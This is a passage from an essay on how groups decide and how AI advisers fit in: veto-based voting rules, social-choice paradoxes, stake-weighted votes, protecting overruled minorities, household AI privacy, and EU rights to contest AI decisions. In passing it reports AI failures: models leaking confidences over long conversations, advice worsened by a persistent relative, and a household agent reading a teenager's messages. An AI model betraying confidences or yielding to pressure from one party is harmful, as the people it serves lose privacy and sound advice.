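| Disapproval Veto Core | Reduced dose, hospice |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core, with or without the comparison in pairs | Reduced dose |

The most elaborate rule satisfies all three principles, and it leaves the family with a plan that only the mother rejects.

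### How often the simpler rules fail

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets: 319 cases in which people had judged four AI answers to an ethical question, 600 simulated elections, nine surveys about political elections, 60 problems about who should receive a kidney, and 60 about how self-driving cars should behave.

In 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, the threshold of half permitted an option that a minority could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core. The Disapproval Veto Core, in turn, permitted options that fewer than half the voters accepted in 52 of the AI cases and in all of the political, kidney and self-driving cases. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both failures in every case, as the proofs guarantee. But in at least 132 of the 175 AI cases with an answer that everybody accepted, it also permitted an answer that somebody rejected.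 Adding the pairwise comparison fixed this problem.

The tests show that the differences between the rules matter in practice, but not that any of the rules is fair to a voter who bears most of the consequences. In the kidney problems, the voters choose between possible recipients, who have no vote.

### Who gets a vote, and what is on the list

All the rules in the table except the mother's veto would give the same result if two members swapped answers, so a rejection of chemotherapy counts the same whether it comes from the patient or the younger son. Treating voters alike makes sense in an election, where everyone will live under the winner, but in this family only one person will receive the drugs. Equal treatment also hides a difference between the husband's objection to home care and the younger son's, because the husband would have to do the lifting and the son would not. Whether someone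 in the mother's position deserves more protection than her numbers give her is a moral question that counting cannot settle.

Under the Disapproval Veto Core, the power to block an option depends on the number of options as well as the number of people. One person can block the option she ranks last only if there are more options than people. With five people and six plans, the mother could block full chemotherapy alone, because she prefers 5/6 of the plans to it, or about 0.83, and she needs more than 0.8. Her oncologist could give her this power by expanding the list from four plans to six, if she preferred both new plans to full chemotherapy. She would lose it if an uncle joined the discussion, because there would then be six people and six plans.

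The elder son could also use the list against her by asking the adviser to add two harsher courses of chemotherapy, which his mother and sister like even less than the full course. The two women would then prefer three of the six plans to the full course. That share is 0.5, and they need more than 0.6 to block the full course, so it would become permissible although nobody had changed their mind about it. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core would still block it here, but its result also depends on which plans are listed.

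The rural council has the opposite problem, because its vote on the triage tool offers only yes or no. To block one of two options, a coalition needs more than half the voters under the Disapproval Veto Core, or more than a third under the approval-weighted version if everyone else accepts the tool. Thirty farm workers among 1,000 voters are too few under either rule, so a proportional veto would not help them unless the council offered many versions of the tool.

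When a language model writes the options, it influences how much power each coalition has. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring a coalition's veto against how likely the model is to produce each statement. If the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can block the insults. The paper contrasts this with the Habermas machine, the Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to approve. Its voting rule for choosing among drafts could let a slight majority make the insult win, even against 99 neutral drafts that voters regard as interchangeable.

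Chooi and colleagues accept that the vetoes will be fair only if voters find the model's spread of options broadly acceptable. In their simulations, language models trying to write common-ground statements usually did well by this measure, but did much worse when poorly matched to the population. A family's adviser might similarly list the standard hospital plans and leave out the option of spending a month at home before deciding. The mother should be able to add plans and challenge near-duplicates before anyone ranks them.

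### When personal control conflicts with unanimity

Another approach is to give each member control over personal matters and let shared preferences settle the rest. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that even very limited personal control can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences. Sen's examples of personal matters include whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

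Suppose a mother's cancer might be hereditary and a clinic has one appointment left for a genetic test. Her elder son would most like his sister to take the appointment, would otherwise take it himself, and would least like it to go unused. His sister would prefer that nobody took it. If one of them must, she would rather go herself, because she thinks her brother would cope badly with the result.

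Suppose a man and a woman have one appointment for a test, and each should control whether they are tested. He would rather take the test than waste the appointment, so him being tested ranks above no one being tested. She would rather waste the appointment than take the test, so no one being tested ranks above her being tested. But both would rather she took the test than he did, so her being tested ranks above him being tested. Every outcome therefore ranks below another one. Sen proved that if at least two people each control a personal matter, no rule can both respect their control and follow unanimous preferences in every case without producing such a circle.

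Most people would probably let the brother take the test. His sister's wish to spare him bad news is about his life, and it gives nobody a reason to test her against her will. An adviser that looked for changes both siblings preferred could miss this and recommend testing her instead of him.

The paradox requires two people who each control a decision, so it does not arise if only the mother's choice of treatment is protected. It can arise if her husband also controls whether he nurses her.

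### When the reasons contradict the verdict

When a family votes on a decision and on each reason for it, the results can also contradict each other. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Suppose a mother can no longer make her own decisions, and her three children must advise on whether to bring her home. They agree that she should come home only if she would have wanted it, nurses can control her pain there, and their father can cope.

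| | She would have wanted it | Nurses can control her pain | Father can cope | Bring her home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elder son | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Younger son | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition has majority support among the children, but none of them wants to bring her home. List and Pettit describe the same pattern in an example where workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. An adviser that followed the majority on each condition would recommend home care, while one that followed the majority on the final decision would recommend against it. List and Pettit prove that this problem affects every procedure that shares certain basic features with majority voting.

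Majority decisions can also come into conflict over time. A family might agree in March to keep a relative out of hospital, in May that someone must be with her every night, and in July that they cannot pay for a nurse. Each decision may have had majority support, but together they could leave the family without a workable plan.

Still, separating the reasons shows that some of them shouldn't be put to a vote. What she would have wanted is a question of evidence. A palliative care nurse knows more about pain relief than the children do, and their father can say whether he can cope. If he says he can't, the family should not bring her home to his care just because two of his children think he can.

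### Weighting votes by stake

If equal votes are unfair to the mother because she has the most to lose, one remedy is to give her more votes. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. Under this rule, strong feelings alone don't give anyone more power. The elder son's rating of 9 for full chemotherapy records what he wants for his mother, so it is poor evidence of his own stake.

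Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote in their own interests, and each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the majority will pick the option with the greatest total benefit. This total can count benefits to people who are badly off for more. They also think equal votes are right for most political elections, because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal.

Suppose the family is choosing between home care and full chemotherapy, and somebody puts the mother's stake at 8, her husband's at 3 and each of the three children's at 1. She holds 8 of the 14 votes, so she decides. But if her husband's stake is 6, because home care would disrupt his sleep and perhaps harm his health, she holds 8 of 17, and her relatives can outvote her if they all agree. Her control over her own treatment would depend on whether someone had scored her husband's stake as a 3 or a 6.

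The theorem also requires new weights for each pair of options. The mother might find the hospice almost as good as home, while the difference for her husband is enormous. He would then have more votes than she does on where she dies. That is reasonable insofar as he would be doing the work of caring for her, but it would also let him outvote her if a paid nurse did all the work and he just disliked having strangers in the house.

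Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes to reflect how much a decision affects each person, so that people have as much say as possible over their own lives. They reject giving extra votes to people who are worse off. They also reject giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. In a family, an equal total would leave the mother with less power over each decision as her illness brought more decisions.

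Angell and Huseby also consider the worry that rich people would get more votes because they have more money at stake. They reply that a large sum of money does not necessarily mean a strong interest. A son who pays the hospital bills may lose more money than anyone else and still have much less at stake than his mother.

Somebody has to set the weights, though, and if the mother's relatives did it, they would be judging one another's suffering. *The Axiom of Consent* warns that stakes can be uncertain, hard to compare or strategically reported. It suggests that sorting affected people into separate classes may be more honest than measuring them all on a single scale. This suits the family, because undergoing chemotherapy and lifting someone at night are different kinds of burden. Muses-Bench, the test of assistants with several users, avoids having to estimate stakes by fixing everyone's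 authority in advance. An adviser that estimated stakes from a family's messages would be letting its own guesses determine how much each objection counts, so it should leave the weights to a rule that the mother has agreed to or the law lays down.

Weighting objections by stake does not necessarily protect small groups either. Thirty farm workers could outvote 970 residents only if the workers' average stake were more than 32 times the residents'. An unreliable triage tool might affect the workers more than the residents, but probably not 32 times more.

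### Why people might exaggerate

Any rule that uses people's ratings or rankings gives them a reason to misreport. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that acts for several people and learns what they want from their behaviour. The machine is designed to increase their total benefit, but each person wants the best result for themselves.

With the ratings used earlier for the mother and her elder son, home care beat full chemotherapy by 14 to 11. If the son rates home care 0 and chemotherapy 10, instead of his honest 4 and 9, chemotherapy wins by 12 to 10. If the mother responds by rating home care 10 and chemotherapy 0, the totals tie at 10, and the adviser can no longer tell who cares more.

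Rankings don't solve the problem, because people can misreport them. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest, but under the Disapproval Veto Core the younger son could rule out the hospice by falsely ranking it below home care. He and his brother would then both rank it last and could block it, leaving only reduced-dose chemotherapy, which he prefers. Fickinger and colleagues draw on a theorem by Allan Gibbard, which implies that people can manipulate any such procedure unless it limits the result to two options or leaves the choice to one person. If the mother decides alone, her relatives gain nothing by misleading the adviser about their preferences, although they may still pressure her.

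Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from choices that have consequences for the people who make them. In a simple vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that gave someone a reason to vote dishonestly fell from a third to a ninth when voters also bore direct consequences of their own votes. A nurse could apply the idea by asking each relative who favours home care which nights they will take. But this gives more influence to relatives with free time and good health, and the mother can't do any of the nursing to show how much she wants to go home.

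### Talking instead of counting

Many families would find this arithmetic absurd. They talk until they reach something everyone can live with, and they would see a vote at a sickbed as a sign that the conversation had failed. They have a good point, because a conversation can improve the options, while a voting rule only chooses among them. If the family found money for a night nurse, the husband might accept home care, which would do more for the mother than most of the voting rules do. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, the younger son could not then block home care alone, and he and his brother agree on only two plans they prefer to it.

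But conversation also affects how much power each person has. Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish influence through reasons that other people accept on reflection from influence through charisma, manipulation or threats. A family discussion can contain all of these, and an adviser reading the transcript may not be able to tell them apart. If the family talks until everybody agrees, the person who can hold out longest in effect has a veto, and a woman of 78 who tires early is unlikely to be that person.

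Dong and colleagues see voting as a complement to deliberation, used when people still disagree after talking. In a family, a private vote may be more useful for checking whether an apparent agreement is real, which is also the purpose of the mother's second private interview.

Dong and colleagues also want the group to be able to identify who blocked an option, so that people can understand and question the result. That is reasonable to ask of a public body, but in a family it could expose someone who spoke in confidence. If the adviser tells five people that two of them ranked full chemotherapy last, the others could probably guess that it was the mother and daughter. The adviser should therefore ask both before sharing even the totals.

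## What protects a member whom the group overrules?

The mother would lose the vote even if her ranking of the care plans were kept private. Once she has asked her family to decide with her, the three relatives who want chemotherapy outnumber her and her daughter, and even some of the fairer rules don't let a lone objector block a decision. She can still take the decision back, but she may not dare to, or may not think it her place. Political philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what should protect people in her position, mostly with religious and ethnic minorities in mind, because a state that lets such a group run its own affairs also gives some members power over others.

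### Who speaks when the group speaks

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought this power usually went to people who were already powerful. In *Susan Okin Responds*, a 1999 reply to critics, she observed that special rights for women do not let powerful women control weaker ones, whereas the rights of cultural groups often reinforce an existing hierarchy. Leaders also have a reason to exaggerate how much their members agree, because a united group is more likely to win concessions from the state.

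Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of minority rights, shares the suspicion. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), he warns that leaders who reject human rights as foreign may be protecting their own position. Members who demand those rights often want a say in what their tradition requires. When the elder son tells the oncologist that "our family doesn't give up", he too is interpreting a tradition that his mother and sister helped make.

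In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a talk given in 2001, Okin insisted that elders or men alone should not represent a group, and her remedy was to talk to the women separately. She particularly wanted to hear from young women, because older ones may find it hard to question rules that have shaped their whole lives, and may owe their standing to having passed those rules on. This is good advice about the daughter, but it is awkward to apply to the mother, who at 78 is the kind of woman whose contentment Okin would doubt, and who is also the only one facing chemotherapy.

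Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has come to want only what her circumstances allow. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines the troubling cases more narrowly, as preferences that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably change if she could examine them in better ones. Khader wants outsiders to work out any change together with the people who hold such preferences, and does not conclude that they are incapable of choosing.

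Suppose the mother asks for the hospice because she "doesn't want to be any trouble". A nurse could find a charity that pays for night care at home, tell her about it, and ask again. If she now wants to go home, her first answer reflected a shortage of help. If she still prefers the hospice, the nurse has less reason to doubt that preference. Either way, the nurse has given her another option without discounting what she said.

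### When support becomes pressure

In *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?* (2008), Anita Ho argues that doctors are often too quick to suspect coercion when a patient changes her mind after talking to her relatives. She writes that considering the family's interests can be part of exercising one's agency, so doctors should follow the patient's expressed wishes unless there is abuse or neglect.

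*She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!*, which discusses a relative who dominated a patient's decisions, draws a similar line. A relative who says "You can't give up now" usually leaves the patient free to decide otherwise, but a credible threat may not. Blackler's *Compromised Autonomy* is concerned with undue pressure that leads a patient to make decisions that conflict with her earlier values.

These approaches can lead to different conclusions. If the elder son weeps and his mother agrees to chemotherapy, comparing her decision with her earlier values would give cause for concern, but Ho would probably accept it. Ho's approach seems better here, because wanting to spare her son is one of her values too. Her change of mind is still a reason to talk to her in private. If the son had said he would stop bringing her medicine, her agreement would count for very little.

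The test is hard to apply because abuse and neglect are often invisible to whoever applies it. An oncologist sees the family for 20 minutes, and an AI adviser on the son's phone has only what he types.

### The case for leaving groups alone

Bhikhu Parekh, another political theorist, thinks outsiders regularly misread deference. In *Varied Moral World*, he describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear the hijab, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw this only as subordination. Parekh admits that women are often brainwashed, but thinks it patronising to assume this whenever a woman rejects the feminist view. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, sees a hint of "divide and rule" in Okin's plan to seek out younger women.

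Protection can also impose one culture's ideal on another, and it may backfire. Okin describes a successful Indian lawyer who divorced his wife after 40 years and left her, at 73, without an income. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims were outraged that the court had interpreted Muslim law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that, in Okin's account, removed divorced Muslim women's claim to support. In 2001 the Supreme Court read the act more generously. The 1986 act was a defeat for women's equality, as Okin says, and the reaction that led to it bears out Parekh's warning that a community under attack may unite to defend itself.

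In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev is especially wary of imposing reform on a group that the state has oppressed, though he makes an exception for serious physical harm. A hospital has less power than a state, but a family that doctors have treated with contempt before may not welcome a doctor who tries to protect their mother from them.

The reply most relevant to the mother is that she may value harmony more than getting her own way. This isn't servile, since most families would be unbearable if everyone insisted on whatever they were entitled to. She will spend her last months among these people, and she might consider a plan that leaves her son estranged worse than some weeks of nausea.

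Preserving harmony is a good reason for her to give way but a poor reason for the others to demand it, since they could also preserve harmony by giving way to her. A doctor who is unsure whether she is yielding freely might ask who yielded last time. If it is always the same person, she may still object but be keeping quiet, even if the family calls this harmony.

### Protecting the group without restricting its members

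Kymlicka tries to keep group rights while limiting what leaders can do with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism, he distinguishes external protections, which a group claims against outsiders to make itself less vulnerable to their power, from internal restrictions, which it claims against its own members. He defends external protections and rejects internal restrictions.

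In the rural district, the distinction fits some cases but not all. If the council refuses to give residents' health records to the company, it protects the district from an outsider. If it forbade residents to ask for a nurse's assessment instead of the triage tool's, it would restrict its members. But the seasonal farm workers' complaint fits neither description, because the council would be letting an outsider in and leaving people who cannot vote to bear part of the risk.

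The distinction is harder to apply in the family. The elder son might ask the hospital to stop calling his mother and to deal with the family instead. He could present this as protection from an intrusive institution, but it would cut her off from the people most likely to tell her about the hospice. Feminist critics make the same point about larger groups. Respecting a Native community's self-government may mean letting its leaders adopt membership rules that discriminate against women. In *Culture Constrains*, Halley also questions whether a group can so easily protect itself without limiting its members.

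Someone must also enforce the limits on a group's power over its members. Kymlicka wants checks on minority leaders, but he notes that many American Indians do not want the US Supreme Court to provide them, because it approved the seizure of their land and they had no representation on it. Many Indian leaders accept the rights in the constitution but object to review by "the court of their conquerors". Kymlicka quotes Joseph Carens's remark that people may "experience a lot of the institution and very little of the principle". He therefore looks for impartial bodies that both sides could trust. The family could have a similar complaint about an adviser supplied by the hospital, particularly if they suspect that the hospital wants to free up the bed.

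### The right to leave

Chandran Kukathas would give groups no special rights. Individuals could form associations and leave them, and the state would otherwise practise a "politics of indifference". The advantage is that no official has to judge whether a way of life is good enough. The serious drawback, which Kukathas accepts in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the state would tolerate communities that "deny conventional medical care to their members (including children)".

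Being able to leave may benefit even people who never do so. Okin, following the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that the terms on which people can leave affect how much say they have while they stay. In Israel, a Jewish woman needs her husband's consent to a religious divorce, as ICLRS's *Border Disputes* (2025) explains. Without the divorce, she cannot remarry under Orthodox law, which would not recognise any later children as legitimate. Her husband can use this power without mentioning it, because they both know how much harder it would be for her to leave.

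Hirschman's argument shows why leaving is a weak safeguard for a sick parent. The mother relies on her family for meals, medicine and lifts to the hospital. If she left, she could not die at home among them, which is what she most wants. *Undue Influence from the Family in Declining COVID-19 Vaccination and Treatment* (2023) reports that elderly patients in Singapore who depend on relatives for care sometimes submit to those relatives' overbearing influence. The elder son can stop visiting whenever he likes. An equal right to leave may therefore strengthen his position more than hers.

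A young child is even worse off. She has no money and nowhere to go, and may not know of any other way to live. If her parents refuse her a blood transfusion, an adult from outside has to step in, but the state Kukathas describes would have little authority to do so. Okin's later article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) is therefore about "realistic" rights of exit.

The farm workers leave the district every year, but they would lose their wages if they left mid-season, and while they stay they have only one clinic. For them, as for the mother, being able to leave helps only if they have somewhere bearable to go. A guaranteed hospice place could do more for her than a general right to leave. Even if she never took it, her sons would know she could refuse chemotherapy without depending on them for a bed.

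### Dividing authority between group and state

In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*, the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar (2000) gave the problem Okin had described its name, the paradox of multicultural vulnerability. A state that gives a minority more authority, in order to treat it fairly, may expose some of its members to mistreatment. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker, 2022) adds that scholars have overlooked the state's part in this. In Israel, for example, state law gives rabbinical courts exclusive jurisdiction over Jewish divorce. The state also lets those courts freeze the assets of a husband who refuses to grant a divorce, revoke his driving licence or jail him, but these sanctions do not always work.

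Shachar proposes joint governance, in which neither the group nor the state has sole authority. The law splits an area such as marriage into separate matters, so a religious court might decide whether a couple are still married while a civil court divides their property. If one authority fails a member, she can take the matter to the other. In *Transformative accommodation* (2001), Shachar hopes that each authority will treat vulnerable members better because it has to "bid" for their loyalty.

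In the cancer family, the mother and her doctors could decide on treatment, while the family decided who sleeps in the next room and who pays for what. She could ask a nurse to bring her the hospital's letters if her sons hid them, or ask her daughter to come to the appointment if the hospital rushed her. This division doesn't work for home care, which is a treatment but also takes up her husband's nights. She also needs energy to turn to the other side for help, and an exhausted patient may simply go along with whoever is in the room.

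Divided authority helps the farm workers more than the other proposals so far. The council could run the clinic while a regional health authority heard complaints from anyone the tool had ranked, whether or not they could vote in the district. The idea is more controversial in the religious cases Shachar had in mind. Cohen (2012), in *The politics and risks of the new legal pluralism*, criticises arrangements in which people's religious status partly determines the law governing their intimate lives.

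### Matters that no group may decide

A simpler answer is to list the matters on which no group may overrule a member. Parekh, despite his doubts about Okin, wants society to demand respect for certain basic rights "but go no further". With such a list, outsiders don't have to judge a whole culture, and people can find out in advance what is on it.

For the mother, the list might include the right to refuse a treatment, speak to staff alone, and keep receiving food and medicine after a disagreement. In the district, it might include emergency care and the right to ask for a nurse's assessment. A child's list would have to differ, because adults sometimes rightly overrule a child who refuses treatment. It might guarantee her necessary medical care and a chance to speak to someone other than her parents.

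A person should be free to decline any of these protections. In *Family requests to withhold the truth from patient*, a teaching case from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, a competent patient prefers not to know what is wrong with her and leaves every decision to her son. The surgeon is unwilling to operate without her own consent, and asks what she will think when she wakes up with a large incision. The surgeon's worry is reasonable, but a protective rule that forced her to hear the diagnosis would override her own choice.

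A list also leaves a good deal unprotected. It can keep the mother from having chemotherapy, but it can't make her husband able to lift her. It also wouldn't help diabetic residents whom the tool slightly underrates, unless it included accurate ranking. Each addition helps somebody but makes the list harder for every family and community to accept.

### Teenagers and household agents

An AI adviser could help a member use these protections, or make them useless by reporting everything she says. Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, asked American families how much such systems should share. They recruited 13 parent-child pairs, with children aged 13 to 15. Parents and children first had separate 20-minute interviews and tried ChatGPT. A week later, each pair spent two hours inventing uses for future AI agents and working out what data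 these would need. Parent and child separately rated their comfort with sharing the data, then drafted family rules together.

The families imagined an AI household manager, a private tutor and a family therapist. A 15-year-old girl liked the idea of an AI she could talk to every day, because some things were hard to discuss with her parents. A 13-year-old boy called a "talking buddy" stupid, but also said AI wouldn't judge him. Parents worried more about privacy, and one father thought the other agents shouldn't automatically have access to what the therapist knew.

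From these sessions, Wen and colleagues derived four privacy principles. The last column applies them to the cancer family.

| Principle | In the proposed household system | For the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Memory segregation | Each agent keeps its own records | What she says alone stays out of the family chat |
| Conversational consent | An agent asks before sharing information with another agent | The adviser asks her, in private, before telling her daughter |
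| Selective sharing | An agent passes on only what is relevant | Her daughter hears that she wants to go home, but not how much she dreads the hospital |
| Progressive memory | The system gradually discards information, except what bears on safety | The adviser deletes old conversations unless she wants to keep them |

There is an exception for teenagers. Parents set criteria for a "duty to disclose", such as a mention of self-harm. If a conversation meets these criteria, the therapist tells the teenager that her parents need to know and helps her prepare to talk to them. If she hasn't told them after an agreed period, the therapist does. If there is immediate danger, it can tell them directly.

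This procedure is humane if the teenager's parents are kind, but the parents choose the threshold. A parent who set it at any mention of a boyfriend or religious doubt would turn the therapist into an informant. The teenager should at least see the criteria before her first conversation. If a parent is the danger, the warning needs to go to another adult, such as a school nurse or doctor.

The therapist's discretion also matters less if another agent reads the teenager's messages. In Wen and colleagues' example, the household manager monitors emails and forum posts on her laptop under preset safety rules. Even if the two agents kept separate records, the manager could still see what she had written to a friend.

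The study can't show how such a system would work, because the families were only imagining it. The families were mostly well off, and a parent who controls a child's every conversation is unlikely to volunteer for a joint session about privacy. The children also had a parent beside them when they helped draft the family rules. Research on children's medical decisions has a similar gap. *Relational autonomy in pediatric healthcare* (Matthiesen, Drumm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 articles and found that most relied on the views of adults.

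### A private channel for dissent

The mother is a competent adult, so nobody else may decide when what she says may be disclosed. Her adviser could offer her a private channel throughout her illness. She could use it to refuse a plan without having to see her son's reaction, or to ask whether the hospice accepts people who have turned down chemotherapy. With her agreement, the adviser could also keep a dated record of her wishes in case she later lost capacity.

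A private channel for objections doesn't protect a patient by itself. Doctors in eastern China intubated a 97-year-old man against his wishes even though he had already told the staff what he wanted. A private objection has to reach someone who can act on it, so the AI adviser should offer to pass the patient's objection to a named nurse or doctor who will see her alone.

The mother decides what the adviser may tell the family, but keeping her confidence is hard. If her son asks whether she has said anything about chemotherapy, "no" might be a lie, and "I can't tell you" suggests that she has. The adviser could avoid both problems by telling the family on the first day that it never says whether anyone has spoken to it alone, and then giving that answer about everyone.

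Its behaviour can also give her away. Suppose it delays sending the family's decision to the oncologist whenever she has objected in private, and delays 30% of other decisions for unrelated reasons. If her son thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance she objected, a delay should raise his estimate to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

or 77%. If the adviser holds every decision for a day, the delay reveals nothing. For the same reason, everyone in the family should have a private conversation each week, so that a closed door does not mark the mother out as the one who is unhappy.

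Discovery is the most serious risk. A message could appear on a locked screen, or the son could scroll back through an account that he pays for. The model might also reveal something itself, since even good models in Muses-Bench kept secrets less well over long conversations. In most families, discovery would lead to a painful argument. For a patient whose relatives hit her or control her medicine, it could lead to violence or the loss of her care. An adviser cannot reliably tell from text which kind of family it is advising.

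The adviser should therefore first ask who else can open the device, and warn her that it cannot guarantee secrecy. If the device is her son's, the adviser would do better to help her get ten minutes alone with a nurse than to invite her to confide in it. It should also let her choose whether to keep a record of the conversation. The record might endanger her, but it could also be evidence that later supports her refusal.

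The farm workers would need similar care. The clinic could accept anonymous complaints about the triage tool and keep them from employers. But if only one worker that season speaks a particular language, a complaint in that language identifies its author, so the clinic should translate and combine complaints before the council sees them.

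## Should the right to contest AI belong to individuals or to groups?

If the clinic combines complaints about its triage tool, the rural council may see that the tool is failing the farm workers. But the council could still do nothing unless somebody has a right to contest the tool. European law gives such rights mainly to the individual affected by a decision. This does little for the farm workers, because none of them can tell from her own wait whether the tool ranks the whole group too low. The woman with cancer has a different problem, because the adviser on her son's phone makes no decision she could contest.

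### What European law offers one person

Suppose the family and the district are both in the European Union (EU). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with that person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it.

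When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person affected has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the result. Guidance suggests that the organisation must review its own decision, but does not specify how (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Conceptualising Contestability*). If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards. Decisions based on health data generally need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

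As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original form, but the EU may change it. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states' first compromise draft dropped a plan to weaken the article. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Parliament should have its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the final negotiations cannot start before then.

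The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including tools for triaging emergency patients. Most of these duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, that law moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as some medical devices, *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a 12-month delay, to August 2028.

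| Provision | What it gives | Who can use it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of some fully automated decisions | The person the decision concerns | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The means and authority to override or stop a high-risk system | Staff who oversee the system | From December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | An assessment of risks to people's rights before first use | Public bodies and some companies must carry it out | From December 2027 |
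| AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint to the supervisory authority | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | In force, but most high-risk duties do not apply yet |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision | The person the decision adversely affects | In force, but of doubtful use before December 2027 |

Article 86 may not apply yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them. A clinic could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules take effect.

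From December 2027, these provisions will give the nurse the power to override the triage tool and the patient a right to an explanation. But if a nurse makes the final decision with the tool's help, the AI Act does not entitle the patient to a new decision.

### When the AI only advises

In the example of the family facing cancer, the AI adviser may recommend full chemotherapy, but the mother decides, either alone or with the family if she has asked them to decide with her. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore does not apply, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

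The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling might also cover a clinic whose nurses always accept the tool's ranking. It seems unlikely to cover relatives who follow a chatbot's advice, because they are not an organisation making a decision about a customer.

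The AI Act does not fill the gap either. Its right to an explanation applies to decisions by a "deployer", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The GDPR also exempts purely household activities, although the company behind the adviser still has to comply with it. The mother could ask that company to send her a copy of the data it holds about her or to delete it, but she would first have to know that her son had uploaded her letters. The account is in his name, so the company might also reasonably hesitate to give his conversations to someone it cannot identify.

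Organisations can exploit the difference between advising and deciding. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, give the example of UnitedHealth, an American health insurer that faces a class action over coverage denials and has emphasised that its tool only advises human decision-makers. In a submission that Lyons and colleagues quote, the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller argue that a right to human review should apply whenever AI has assisted a decision, even if a human makes it. That is a good rule to apply to insurers, because a patient cannot see whether the decision-maker studied her file or just accepted the tool's recommendation.

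It would do little for the mother, because humans already make the decision in her case. If she objects to chemotherapy, she can tell her oncologist, who cannot legally treat her without her consent while she has capacity. Medical law protects her choice of treatment better than AI law does. But she has no way to find out what the AI adviser told her son, or to correct what he told it about her.

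She also could not discover a fault that affects many families. CareDistance needed hundreds of cases to show that a persistent relative can worsen an AI's advice. A son who has had one persuasive conversation has no reason to suspect the fault, and his mother may never see the conversation.

### What contestation is for

In 2019 the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI, including an efficient process for challenging an algorithm's use or output. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions, out of 116, that discussed contestability or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. Some treated contestability as a democratic right that matters for its own sake. Others valued it as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy, and a group at Monash University pointed out that without contestability, system failures could go undetected for a long time.

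Lyons and colleagues found broad agreement that contestation protects individuals, but who should contest a decision depends on the purpose of contesting it. An association should not contest a patient's treatment without asking her if the purpose is to respect her autonomy. When the purpose is to find faulty systems, it hardly matters who complains, and a statistician with access to the clinic's records may be more useful than any patient.

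Several submissions called for more than an individual right to contest AI. Some called for class actions, because an AI system is more likely to affect people through their membership of a group. A forum at the consulting firm KPMG did not want the burden of challenging a system to fall only on its victims. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner proposed letting people contest an algorithm that might affect them in future, which would help next season's farm workers. But most submissions came from academia and business, so they provide little evidence of what people like the farm workers want.

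Contesting a decision also differs from asking for an explanation. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that an explanation may show how a system reached its result without showing whether it followed the relevant rules. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated prices rose by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa first said the algorithm had acted autonomously. Germany's competition authority rejected that excuse but cleared the airline on other grounds.

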